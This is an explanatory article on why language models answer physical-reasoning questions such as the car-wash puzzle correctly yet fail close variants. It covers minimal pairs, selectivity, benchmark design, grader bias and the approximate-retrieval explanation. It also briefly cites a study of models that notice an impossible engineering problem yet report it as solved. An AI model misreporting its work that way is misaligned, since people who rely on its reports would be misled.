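# Why Language Models Solve Some Physical-Reasoning Problems and Fail Close Variants

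## Success on one question and failure on a close variant

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. They answer many questions about the physical world correctly, but then fail on *variants*, which are versions of those questions with a small, deliberate change to a word, a number or some detail of the setup. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, classes this as a robustness problem, meaning that performance looks adequate until someone varies the question. Researchers still disagree about why a system solves the original and misses the variant.

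### The car-wash question

The best-known recent case spread across social media in February 2026. A user says they want to wash their car and adds, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. That requirement is a *hidden constraint*, an unstated condition that decides the answer. It competes with a *cue*, a prominent detail that suggests an answer. Here the cue is the short distance, which suggests walking.

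*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a post on the social network Mastodon by Kévin (@knowmadd), who tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral and got "walk" from all four. The post then reached the discussion site Hacker News, where it drew 943 comments. Kévin's post may not have been the first of its kind. In Taiwan, *洗車場距離50公尺「開車去還走路去」？* (柯, 2026) reported as early as 13 February on a screenshot from X in which ChatGPT recommended walking, partly because the drive might get the car dirty. *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (Metz, 2026) credits Anuradha Weeraman, a Sri Lankan software engineer, with a version from some months earlier about a repair shop 50 metres away.

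Four chatbots and a screenshot are anecdotes. The first broad count came from Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, who sent the question to 53 models through Opper, a service that passes requests on to many companies' systems. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times:

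| Correct answers in ten runs | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Grok-4 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 | GLM-5, Grok-4.1 with reasoning, GPT-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek v3.2 |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, every Llama and Mistral model |

The models tested date from early 2026 or before, and each was run only ten times. A model that answers correctly one time in ten will still fail ten times in a row about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power), so "never right" means never in ten tries. Likewise, a model that fails one time in ten has the same chance of getting all ten right. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least, chance is an unlikely explanation, because Jo also asked it a 100-metre version twenty times with no added instructions and got no correct answers. Wunderlich's partner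 firm polled 10,000 people, and only about seven in ten chose the correct answer, "drive".

Most wrong answers gave reasons that would be sensible for a short trip, such as saving fuel and avoiding the nuisance of parking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer included the point that driving might make sense if the car had to go through an automatic wash, but its final choice was "walk". Claude Opus 4.5 answered that the user should walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar got the right answer on the single run, but its argument was that walking burns calories, that food production pollutes, and that driving 50 metres is therefore cleaner. In the ten later runs it gave much the same argument and concluded "walk" every time. A count of correct answers would not show that Sonar's correct answer had nothing to do with where the car was.

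### An earlier case: GPT-3 in 2020

The complaint predates the chat assistants. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, made it in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020) about GPT-3, the text generator OpenAI had announced that May. They wrote the openings of short everyday stories, and a colleague with access to the system had GPT-3 continue them.

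In one prompt, someone with a bad cold absentmindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, cannot smell anything, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In another, a host wants to move a dining table through a doorway that is too narrow for it. GPT-3 had the host cut the door in half with a table saw and remove the top half. A person would tip the table on its side or take its legs off. A table saw is also fixed into a workbench, so it cannot be used on a door that is still standing.

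Marcus and Davis then reworked the juice story. They introduced it as one of several questions about mixtures, some dangerous and some safe, and offered two options. GPT-3 picked the safe one. They concluded that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work, and that GPT-3 has learned how words go with other words but nothing about juice or doors. They thought "You are now dead" appeared because phrases like it often follow sentences like the ones in the prompt. An optimist, they wrote, will instead conclude that GPT-3 has the necessary knowledge and that the first wording merely confused it.

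The evidence for either conclusion was weak. Marcus and Davis used only a handful of prompts, which they had chosen themselves. The reworked version also changed more than the wording, because it added that some mixtures were harmless and gave GPT-3 an even chance of guessing correctly. GPT-3 was also continuing a story rather than answering a question, and stories that dwell on a character's lost sense of smell often lead to a poisoning. Still, the disagreement has lasted. When a system answers one version correctly and another wrongly, one side judges its ability by the success and the other by the failure.

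### Training, sampling and reasoning models

Much of that disagreement concerns what a program can learn from text. Computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes how the training works in her 2026 Yale Review essay *Jagged Intelligence*. Developers give the model a passage with the last word missing, and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. After "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he", the word *deserved* should get a high probability and *grapes* a very low one. A separate program compares the output with the actual next word and adjusts the model's parameters, which are the strengths of the connections in its network, to make that word more probable next time. GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters. Developers repeat the adjustment over enormous quantities of web pages, books and transcripts.

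This produces a text predictor, which developers then turn into an assistant by training it on conversations, instructions and human preferences. For the preferences, workers compare several responses to the same prompt, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. The model learns physical facts mostly from what people have written. People very often write "It's only a two-minute walk" about a short distance, but few have ever needed to write that a car must be present to be washed.

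When the finished model answers a user, the software draws a word (strictly a *token*, which may be part of a word) from the model's probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. This drawing is *sampling*, and it is why the same prompt can get different answers. A setting known as temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. If the model gives word *i* a score *z*ᵢ, then at temperature *T* the chance of drawing that word is

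exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) ÷ Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose that everything hangs on one word, and that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "walk" 70% and "drive" 30%. At 0.7 the split becomes roughly 77 to 23. As the temperature approaches zero, "walk" comes out every time, and a moderate preference looks like a settled conviction. Jo used 0.7 rather than 0 for this reason.

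Early draws also affect later ones, because each new word depends on the text so far. A reply that opens with how short the distance is will probably go on to recommend walking. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "drive" in four of Wunderlich's ten runs, once with the explanation that the car needs to be at the car wash. In other runs it wrote that 50 metres takes less than a minute on foot. Because the replies vary, estimating the model's success rate on this prompt requires repeated runs.

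A *reasoning model* is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Developers train it largely through reinforcement learning, which Metz describes as practice on thousands of problems, from which the system learns which methods lead to the right answer. The written steps become part of the text the model works from, so it may write down an unstated fact before it settles on an answer. The method works best where software can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, but household advice rarely has known correct answers to check against.

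On the car-wash question, the extra reasoning steps can matter a lot. Grok-4.1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes Chris Hay, an IBM scientist, who observed that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. That seems right as a tendency, but Wunderlich's results include clear exceptions. Kimi K2 Thinking was right two times out of ten and Sonar Reasoning Pro never was, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and rather old model, was right every time. Presumably the extra steps help when they cover the car's location and don't just go over the distance again.

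### Two kinds of change

"The model fails when the question changes" can describe two quite different faults, and much confusion comes from treating them as one.

A *meaning-preserving change* leaves the correct answer the same. It may only reword the question, and Song and colleagues cite several studies in which logically equivalent prompts got different results. It may also alter a fact that does not matter. If the car wash is 8,500 metres away instead of 50, the user should still drive, for the same reason. A competent reasoner would answer both versions the same way, but the models as a group did not. Opper's *I want to wash my car*, an undated poll, set the distance at 50 metres, and 37 of 50 votes were for "walk". At 8,500 metres, Opper counted 44 of 46 votes for "drive". The longer distance had removed the cue to walk. Amazon's Nova Lite, for example, answered correctly at 8,500 metres,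 but its stated reason was that the walk would be long and tiring, which is true but unrelated to washing a car.

An *answer-changing edit* alters one relevant fact so that a different answer is correct. In one such edit from *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the user goes to the same nearby car wash to buy a gift card. Walking is now the better choice because the car can stay where it is, and a competent reasoner changes its answer. Another edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp. In both cases, the original and edited questions form a *minimal pair*, meaning that they differ only in the fact being tested.

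A test needs both kinds of change, because each misses a fault that the other can catch. A model that recommends driving whenever anyone mentions a car wash would pass the original question, the 8,500-metre version and any number of rewordings. It would fail only the gift card version, because its answer stays the same when a relevant fact changes. Another model might switch correctly between washing the car and buying the card, but only in that exact phrasing. It would pass the minimal pair but fail a rewording, because its answer changes when no relevant fact has.

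Sampling complicates both comparisons, because results vary even when the question stays the same. When Opper repeated the 50-metre question in another session, "walk" took 28 of 44 votes (64%), compared with 74% in the first. A ten-point difference between a question and its variant would therefore mean little in polls of this size. The jump to 96% for "drive" at 8,500 metres is far too large for sampling to explain.

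### Jagged intelligence

The general term for this unevenness is *jagged intelligence*. According to Metz, Andrej Karpathy, a founding researcher at OpenAI, coined it in 2024 for systems that do some things extremely well and fail badly at others, where "it's not always obvious which is which". Metz uses it mainly to compare whole fields, noting that AI is advancing rapidly in mathematics and programming but struggles elsewhere.

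Mitchell's essay in The Yale Review applies the term more narrowly, to excellent performance on certain problems and surprising failure on similar ones. She argues that a person's skill at one task is a fair guide to their skill at similar tasks. For example, a teenager who can work out how to get a sofa round a corner can be trusted to get a table through a doorway. That inference fails for language models, which undermines much ordinary testing, because it assumes that a correct answer to one question helps predict performance on the next. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that these models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. Metz reports that the economist Alex Imas is more hopeful and thinks the weaknesses are disappearing. Many of those that Karpathy and others pointed out in 2024 and early 2025 have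 indeed gone.

The term describes the pattern but doesn't explain it. People have proposed five explanations, some of which are compatible. The first is that a model reproduces answers to problems that resemble its training data, and goes wrong when a variant looks familiar but needs a different solution. The second is that the model has the physical fact but fails to apply it because a prominent cue outweighs it. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) calls this salience bias. The third is that the model has no unified picture of the situation, only many local rules, such as "short distance, so walk", which combine well in some cases and badly in others. The fourth, a broader claim, is that text alone cannot teach physical reasoning, because such reasoning requires something that comes only from acting in the world. The fifth is that much of the fault lies with the test, because a trick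 question, ambiguous wording or a faulty scoring rule can make a sound reasoner look like a poor one.

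## Measuring whether an answer depends on the right fact

A model that answers "drive" to the car-wash question may have considered where the car is. Or it may recommend driving for any errand that involves a car, or favor whichever option has less that could go wrong. All three would produce the same answer, so we can't tell from one correct answer which of them led to it.

A model's stated reasons are a limited guide to whether its answer depends on the right fact. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a small follow-up to Jo's experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the 100-metre version twenty times, with a set of reasoning instructions embedded in a longer, production-style prompt. Five answers mentioned that the car has to be at the car wash but didn't recommend driving, four recommended driving without mentioning this, and only two did both. The study scored answers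 with text-matching rules, and twenty answers are too few for the exact counts to mean much. Still, a model clearly can recommend the right action without giving the right reason, or give the reason without recommending the action.

A minimal pair, such as washing the car and buying the gift card, is more informative. The answer will switch from "drive" to "walk" if the model took account of the car's location, but not if the model just tends to recommend driving.

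Researchers were building tests this way well before the car-wash question. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Artzi and colleagues, 2020) proposed testing models on small groups of very similar items and giving credit only when a model gets every item in a group right. Under that rule, a model that always says "drive" scores zero on the car-wash pair, but a model that guesses at random between the two answers still gets both versions right a quarter of the time.

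### Selectivity

Li and colleagues, who devised the gift-card version, use a measure that gives the coin-tosser nothing. Each of their scenarios has an *Active* version, in which the hidden constraint applies, and a *Removed* version, in which it does not. The *constrained action* is the one that the constraint would require, such as driving. Let pA be the proportion of Active answers that choose the constrained action, and pR the proportion of Removed answers that choose that same action. *Selectivity* is the difference:

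S = pA − pR

A model that always answers "drive" has pA = 1 and pR = 1, so S = 0. A model that answers at random has pA = 0.5 and pR = 0.5, so S is also 0. A model that always answers "drive" for washing the car and "walk" for buying the card has S = 1.

Selectivity converts easily into a more familiar score. The constrained action is correct in the Active version, so accuracy there is pA. In the Removed version it is wrong, so accuracy there is 1 − pR. The average of the two is the *balanced accuracy*:

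[pA + (1 − pR)] ÷ 2 = (1 + S) ÷ 2

An ordinary test asks only Active questions and reports pA. Subtracting the balanced accuracy from pA gives the amount by which the ordinary test flatters the model:

pA − (1 + pA − pR) ÷ 2 = (pA + pR − 1) ÷ 2 = [pR − (1 − pA)] ÷ 2

In the last form, 1 − pA is the rate of *missed constraints*, where the model ignores a constraint that applies, and pR is the rate of *over-applied constraints*, where it answers as if the constraint applied when it does not. Ordinary accuracy is too high by half of the over-applied rate minus the missed rate. If the model misses constraints more often than it over-applies them, this difference is negative and ordinary accuracy is too low.

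In Li and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had a pA of 0.916 and a pR of 0.306. Its selectivity is 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610, which makes its balanced accuracy 0.805, a gap of 0.111 from its pA. An ordinary test, using only Active questions, would show 92% accuracy, or about one error in twelve, but the error rate rises to about one in five when both versions are counted.

Selectivity has two weaknesses. It counts both errors equally, although one can matter much more than the other. Someone who walks to the car wash cannot get the car washed, while someone who drives 50 metres for a gift card only wastes a little petrol. Selectivity also measures only behaviour. A model that associates "washed" with "drive" and "gift card" with "walk" will answer both questions correctly without working out where the car needs to be. A single pair cannot rule out this explanation, but it becomes less likely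 if the model also answers correctly across many different scenarios.

### Two benchmarks of hidden constraints

Li and colleagues built two benchmarks, and they treat them quite differently in the revised paper. The Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB) is the broader and looser of the two. It has 500 prompts: 142 Active scenarios, 141 Removed rewrites, 187 variants that alter how strong the cue is or how explicitly the prompt states the constraint, and 30 controls. The cues suggest that an option is closer, faster or cheaper, or that it suits the job because of its name, such as a petrol station for a tyre repair. Fourteen models each gave ten free-form answers to every prompt, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded all the answers.

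The models averaged 84.2% correct on the Active scenarios, but only 61.5% on *presence* constraints, the car-wash type, in which some object has to be at the destination. Scores on these ranged from 29.4% for Llama 4 Scout to 91.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

An earlier version of the paper led with a different result, that no model got more than 75% of the prompts right in all ten attempts. That figure pooled all 500 prompts, including the Removed rewrites and the controls. In the revised version, Li and colleagues warn that it does not measure how well models handle hidden constraints. Pooling can even reverse a conclusion. For example, adding one instruction raised Llama 4 Scout's overall score but lowered its accuracy on the Active scenarios.

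CORE-100 is the smaller and stricter benchmark. Li and colleagues rebuilt scenarios from HOB so that the Active and Removed versions differ by a single edit. The edit can change the length by at most two words, and it must keep the user's goal, the two options and the answer format the same. Models must pick one of the two options, and a simple program reads the choice.

Five trained human raters then judged each version of every scenario. A scenario was kept only if at least four raters preferred the constrained action in the Active version, at least four preferred the alternative in the Removed version, and two auditors agreed that only the intended fact had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 were kept. Some of the rejected scenarios relied on false or doubtful constraints, so a model that ignored them might have been right. One assumed that household bleach is unsuitable for chlorinating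 a swimming pool, which is at least debatable, and another assumed that a jewellery shop won't replace a watch battery, which many will.

In July 2026 ten models answered every CORE-100 prompt seven times. The table sets the results by type of constraint beside those from HOB.

| Constraint | Example | HOB: Active accuracy | CORE-100: pA | CORE-100: pR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car must be at the car wash | 61.5% | 0.729 | 0.188 |
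| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% | 0.923 | 0.206 |
| Validity | A car with a flat tyre is not fit to drive | 93.3% | 0.995 | 0.215 |
| Scope | The petrol station doesn't repair tyres | 83.9% | 0.996 | 0.214 |
| Procedural | The shop has already closed | 81.7% | 0.997 | 0.280 |

Missed constraints are concentrated in the presence scenarios, while over-applied constraints occur at a fairly similar rate in every type. GPT-5.4 chose the constrained action in only 47% of its answers to presence scenarios, but in all of its answers to the other four types. When the user asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models said "drive" 46% of the time on average. Only 16 of the 100 scenarios concern presence, and Li and colleagues call this breakdown exploratory, but presence is also the hardest type in HOB by a wide margin.

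### A different ranking

Adding the Removed versions changes which models look best. This table lists the models in order of selectivity, which is also their order by balanced accuracy.

| Model | Active accuracy (pA) | Removed accuracy (1 − pR) | Selectivity | Rank on Active alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.883 | 0.876 | 2 (tied) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.964 | 0.879 | 0.843 | 5 |
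| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.993 | 0.833 | 0.826 | 2 (tied) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.816 | 0.816 | 1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.987 | 0.808 | 0.795 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.940 | 0.774 | 0.714 | 6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.901 | 0.751 | 0.652 | 8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.763 | 0.637 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.694 | 0.610 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.606 | 0.410 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6, one of the five models with a perfect record in Wunderlich's car-wash runs, missed no constraints here either. It dropped to fourth because it also chose the constrained action in 18% of its answers to the Removed questions. DeepSeek R1 missed a few constraints but over-applied them less often, and rose from fifth to second. GPT-5.4 fell behind Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, though it beat both on the Active questions.

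The ranking near the top is uncertain, because second and fifth place differ in selectivity by only 0.048, or about five scenarios in a hundred. The direction of the bias is more reliable, because Active accuracy overstates the performance of all ten models.

The results are similar when counted by scenario. Li and colleagues took each model's most frequent choice in each version of a scenario and checked whether it switched correctly between versions. DeepSeek V4 Pro switched correctly in 88 of the 100 scenarios and chose the constrained action both times in the other 12. GPT-5.4 switched correctly in 63, chose the constrained action both times in 29, and ignored the constraint both times in 8. Llama 4 Scout switched correctly in 41.

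For comparison, human raters chose the constrained action in 96.5% of Active ratings and 9.8% of Removed ones, a selectivity of 0.867. This is close to DeepSeek V4 Pro's selectivity, but Li and colleagues call the human figure optimistic because the same ratings were used to select the scenarios. A scenario stayed in the benchmark only if at least 80% of its raters chose the constrained action in the Active version and at most 20% did in the Removed one, so human selectivity was at least 0.6 on every scenario that remained. People who had no part in the selection would probably agree less. The same pool of raters also took part in all three rounds of checking and saw revised versions of 40 scenarios they had already judged.

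### Repeated answers and reworded questions

Even a well-built pair can give a misleading result if the model answers each question only once. Its selectivity on the pair can then only be 1, 0 or −1, and a model whose answers vary from sample to sample can get any of these scores by chance.

HOB samples ten answers per prompt, which can reveal inconsistency that a single answer would miss. On average, 84.2% of individual Active answers were correct, but the models got all ten right on only 69.3% of the prompts. Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 tie on this stricter count at 81.7%, although Kimi gave more correct answers overall, 93.5% against 88.9%. Kimi's errors were mostly occasional, while Opus tended to fail the same prompt repeatedly. The stricter count should be read with care because even a model with a 95% chance of answering correctly on each draw would get all ten right only about 60%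 of the time.

Resampling answers to one wording of a question does not show how a model would answer another wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) tested four fairly small or old models, including GPT-4o, on about 400 questions covering facts, common misconceptions and school mathematics. Each question came in seven equivalent wordings, and the models answered every wording five times. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers differed in correctness more often when they were to different wordings than when they were to the same wording. On the misconceptions, for instance, Qwen-3 8B's answers differed in correctness 6.6% of the time within a wording and 17.2% of the time across wordings. In the one exception, the model got almost everything in the set wrong, which left little room for disagreement.

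The Active and Removed versions of a pair necessarily differ in wording, so when a model switches its answer on one pair, either the new fact or the new wording may have caused the switch. CORE-100 samples seven answers to a single wording, which controls for sampling noise but not for phrasing. It reduces phrasing effects by using 100 different scenarios and keeping the edits very small.

### Edits that change too much

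HOB's edits changed more than the constraint. In the Active version of its car-wash pair, the user needs the car washed before a road trip tomorrow, and the car wash is five minutes from their apartment. In the Removed version, the user has to pick up a gift card from the counter for a friend's birthday, so the errand, occasion and deadline change too. Neither version specifies whether the five minutes are on foot or by car, and a person might reasonably drive if they are by car.

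Li and colleagues ran the same audit on 100 pairs from each benchmark. The two versions in a pair differed in length by an average of 10.2 words in HOB and a quarter of a word in CORE-100. Only 4 of the HOB pairs met the limits on length and similarity that all 100 CORE-100 pairs met. The gift-card scenario illustrates the idea well, but it was left out of CORE-100 because it was one of 15 that failed human validation even after a rewrite.

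The looser pairs may also have given some models too much credit. On HOB, GPT-OSS-120B did better on the Removed versions (87.2%) than on the Active ones (70.6%), and the first version of the paper treated this as a sign of genuine reasoning. On CORE-100, the model did worse on Removed (76.3%) than on Active (87.4%), and its selectivity was the third lowest. The benchmarks also differ in their scenarios, answer format and grading, so the edits may not be the only reason the results differ.

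Comparisons between strong and weak cues had a similar problem. The first version of the paper reported 62.8% accuracy with strong cues, 56.2% with medium ones and 59.6% with weak ones, which suggested that cue strength hardly mattered. In the revised version, Li and colleagues compare only the 19 scenarios that exist in all three strengths. Accuracy on these is 70.0% with strong cues, 76.1% with medium ones and 84.3% with weak ones, so the earlier conclusion was wrong for these scenarios. The revision also counts individual correct answers instead of prompts with ten correct answers, so matching the scenarios may explain only part of the change in results.

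### Questions kept because a model failed them

People often build collections of trick questions by writing a question, trying it on a model, and keeping it if the model fails. The resulting set of hard cases can be useful, but the failure rate on it does not measure how common failure is.

Suppose a model reliably fails 50 out of 1,000 everyday questions and makes random errors on 5% of the rest. Its true failure rate is a little under 10%. A developer who asks each question once and keeps the failures will have just under 100 questions. Retesting each of these five times and keeping those the model mostly fails removes nearly all the random errors and leaves 50 questions, on which the model scores zero. The retests confirm that each failure is real, but the developer can't calculate a failure rate without the 950 discarded questions.

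SaliTrap, the benchmark in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, includes only questions that a strong model failed. Its developers say explicitly that they aimed to expose weaknesses rather than estimate how often they occur.

*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), which tests knowledge about Taiwan, gives a rare measurement of how such selection affects a score. The published version keeps only the 1,696 of 2,665 original questions that at least one of seven models got wrong. Qwen3.8-27B, which played no part in the selection, scored 72.0% on the full set and 59.0% on the published one, so it must have got about 95% of the discarded questions right. The filter was lenient, since one failure among seven models was enough to keep a question, and a stricter one would presumably lower the score more.

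However, selection did not distort the comparison between models. Qwen3.8-27B came within about a point of the seven models' average on both sets. A set chosen for difficulty can still show which of two models is better, even if it badly overstates how often each one fails.

The same caution applies to *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), for which linguists wrote grammatical and ungrammatical sentences in 30 languages and selected those that were hardest for current models. The best of more than 50 models scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, even though many of the models translate competently. Because the sentences were selected for difficulty, this result does not show that the models are near chance on grammar in general.

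Selecting the questions that models fail also selects defective ones, because no model can get a question right if it has no correct answer. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images as well as text, tested 12 models on 23,250 existing questions. All 12 failed 695 of them, and manual checks found that 27.8% of those were defective. The defects included ambiguous questions and scoring that could not reliably recognise a correct answer. This rate is far higher than an earlier estimate, cited in the paper, that about 3.3% of labels in ten major benchmarks are wrong, although the two figures count different kinds of fault.

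If a model's failures guided the choice of topic, writing fresh questions does not remove the effect of that choice. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) screened problem types on Claude Sonnet 5 before generating the questions for its main test. The paper acknowledges this limitation and restricts its conclusions to the five types it used.

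CORE-100 avoids this problem because its scenarios had to produce agreement among people, not errors from a model. It still cannot show how often models mishandle hidden constraints in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues wrote every scenario around a cue and a constraint that conflict, and nobody knows what share of real requests have that structure.

### Graders that know what the question tests

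Researchers often use another language model to grade free-form answers, and they usually tell it what the question tests. If both versions of a minimal pair share the same grading instructions, a note such as "the drive-through requires a vehicle" will be false for the Removed version.

Li and colleagues measured how much giving a grader the constraint from the Active version reduces its accuracy. They had GPT-5.4 grade 480 CORE-100 answers twice, and the correct grades were already known. When given only the question, the correct answer and the model's response, GPT-5.4 graded all 480 correctly. When also given the constraint, it still correctly graded all 360 answers to prompts in which the constraint applied, but only 25 of the 120 Removed answers. It marked 95 of the 96 correct Removed answers wrong.

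The grader correctly marked the remaining 24 answers wrong. In total it failed 119 of the 120, so the models' accuracy on the Removed questions would have appeared to be under 1% when it was actually 80%. A researcher using this grader would have concluded that the models almost always over-apply constraints. The grader's instructions included the correct answer, but the grader apparently gave more weight to the extra line about the constraint.

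HOB's own grader, Qwen3-32B, had better instructions, which stated that the constraint no longer applied in Removed questions. Even so, two people who regraded 300 of the answers agreed with its grades less often on Removed questions (87% and 75%) than on the others (89% to 97%). Qwen3-32B also graded its own answers along with the other models' answers.

CORE-100 does not need such a grader, because models must choose between two options and the program could read at least 99.3% of their answers. However, it cannot record an answer that falls between the two. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 told Wunderlich's user to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. The reply showed that the model had connected the wash with the car but lost track of where the car was, whereas a forced choice would have recorded only "walk".

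## The view that models recall answers to familiar problems

The first of the five explanations is that a model gives whatever answer usually follows similar questions, even after someone has changed a fact that affects the correct answer. Next-word training strengthens whatever makes the actual next word more probable, and recalling a phrase can do this as well as working out the answer can.

### Approximate retrieval

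The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls this process *approximate retrieval*. A language model rebuilds a likely answer one word at a time, whereas a database returns a stored record exactly. The model can therefore blend material from many sources without necessarily reproducing any one of them. Kambhampati attributes both the apparent creativity of these systems and their false statements to this blending, so a model's ability to write new sentences is not evidence against his view.

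Kambhampati uses planning as a stricter test. A planner must know what each action requires and changes, and must assemble actions into a sequence in which no step prevents a later one from working. He thinks that models supply much of the knowledge but can't assemble the sequence unless they have seen a nearly identical case.

Interviewers once liked to ask why manhole covers are round. As Kambhampati points out, the first candidates asked may have had to reason about it, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions. A model trained on much of the web has processed far more of these lists than any person could read.

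The car-wash question was probably new to most models in February 2026, but questions about walking or driving a short distance were not. In nearly all of those, only the traveller has to arrive, so the answer is to walk. Approximate retrieval can explain why models wrongly gave the same answer to the car-wash question, but it can explain almost any error, because someone who already knows the wrong answer can usually find a familiar problem that it would have fitted. To test the idea, researchers have to predict which questions a model will get wrong.

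### Predictions from how common a text is

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, made predictions of this kind. (Autoregression here means predicting each word from the words before it.) They reasoned that a model should be more accurate when the task, the input and the correct answer are all common in internet text. Common tasks and inputs should be easier because the model has had more practice with them. Common answers should be easier for a different reason, which follows from Bayes' rule:

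P(answer | question) ∝ P(question | answer) × P(answer)

The last term is how likely the answer is as a piece of text, whatever the question. In a task with only one correct answer it shouldn't matter, because P(question | answer) ought to be zero for every wrong answer. But a trained network rarely gives an exact zero. Suppose the network estimates that the correct answer fits the question ten times better than a wrong one, but the wrong one is fifty times more common as text. The wrong answer then comes out five times more likely. McCoy and colleagues claim only that a text predictor should behave much as if it computed the two terms separately, not that it does.

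Researchers tested this view on tasks with a simple, fixed method, such as decoding a shift cipher, which moves each letter a set number of places along the alphabet. People on internet forums often use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers but rarely use a shift of 12, although the decoding method is the same. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. When the same sentence was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

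McCoy and colleagues made unlikely sentences by taking ordinary ones from a news site, replacing some words with improbable ones and shuffling the result. GPT-4's accuracy fell in every comparison below.

| What varied | Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Translate into Pig Latin, or into a rare variant of it | 42% | 23% |
| Answer | Decode a shift of 13 | 51% | 13% |
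| Answer | Reverse a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Input | Encode with a shift of 13 | 21% | 11% |

The common and rare versions of each task require equally complex methods, so the method's difficulty can't explain gaps this large. McCoy and colleagues claim only that rare cases are harder for models, and their results don't show that GPT-4 could not do them. They mostly used plain prompts and acknowledge that asking for intermediate steps can raise accuracy substantially.

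Reasoning models are a natural test of the idea because they are trained to do more than produce likely text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the tasks on a preview version of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The gap in accuracy between common and rare tasks almost vanished. o1 scored 100% when forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% when using the second letters. A gap reappeared on harder material, such as words that all began with *i*, which o1 sorted better in alphabetical order than in reverse. The probability of the answer still affected accuracy considerably, which on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least likely sentences to 92% for the most likely.

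For the car-wash question, this suggests a milder claim than Kambhampati's. "Walk" is a likely continuation after a mention of 50 metres, so a model will answer "drive" only if it represents fairly strongly that the car has to be at the car wash.

### Blocksworld with disguised names

Kambhampati's group tested for recall differently, by hiding the familiar words in Blocksworld, an old exercise in automated planning. *AlgoPilot* (2026) gives the rules: a robot can pick up a block, put it down, stack it on another block or unstack it, and can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. If block A sits on block B and the goal is to have B on A, the robot must unstack A, put it down, pick up B and stack it on A. A program can check whether any proposed plan works, so nobody has to judge it by how sensible it sounds.

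GPT-4 solved about 30% of these problems in the group's early tests, and the group wanted to know whether it was planning or remembering. They kept the rules the same but renamed the actions and objects, so that the robot might "attack" or "overcome" something instead of picking it up or stacking it. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) gives results for 600 problems with three to five blocks, in ordinary form and in the disguised form, called Mystery Blocksworld. The table shows how many each system solved without a worked example in the prompt.

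| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 329 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |
| Fast Downward, a conventional planning program | 600 | 600 |

The results for the first three models are close to what approximate retrieval predicts. If those models had been working from the rules, the names should have mattered much less.

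Disguised names would make the task harder for people too, because a word like "attack" already has a meaning that the reader has to keep suppressing. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) distinguishes deceptive names like this from non-specific ones, and *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) uses neutral labels such as "act3" for "stack". The comparison with Fast Downward doesn't answer the objection, because a conventional planner treats names as arbitrary symbols, so changing them doesn't make the task harder for it. A fair comparison would test people on the disguised rules, perhaps with pencil and paper.

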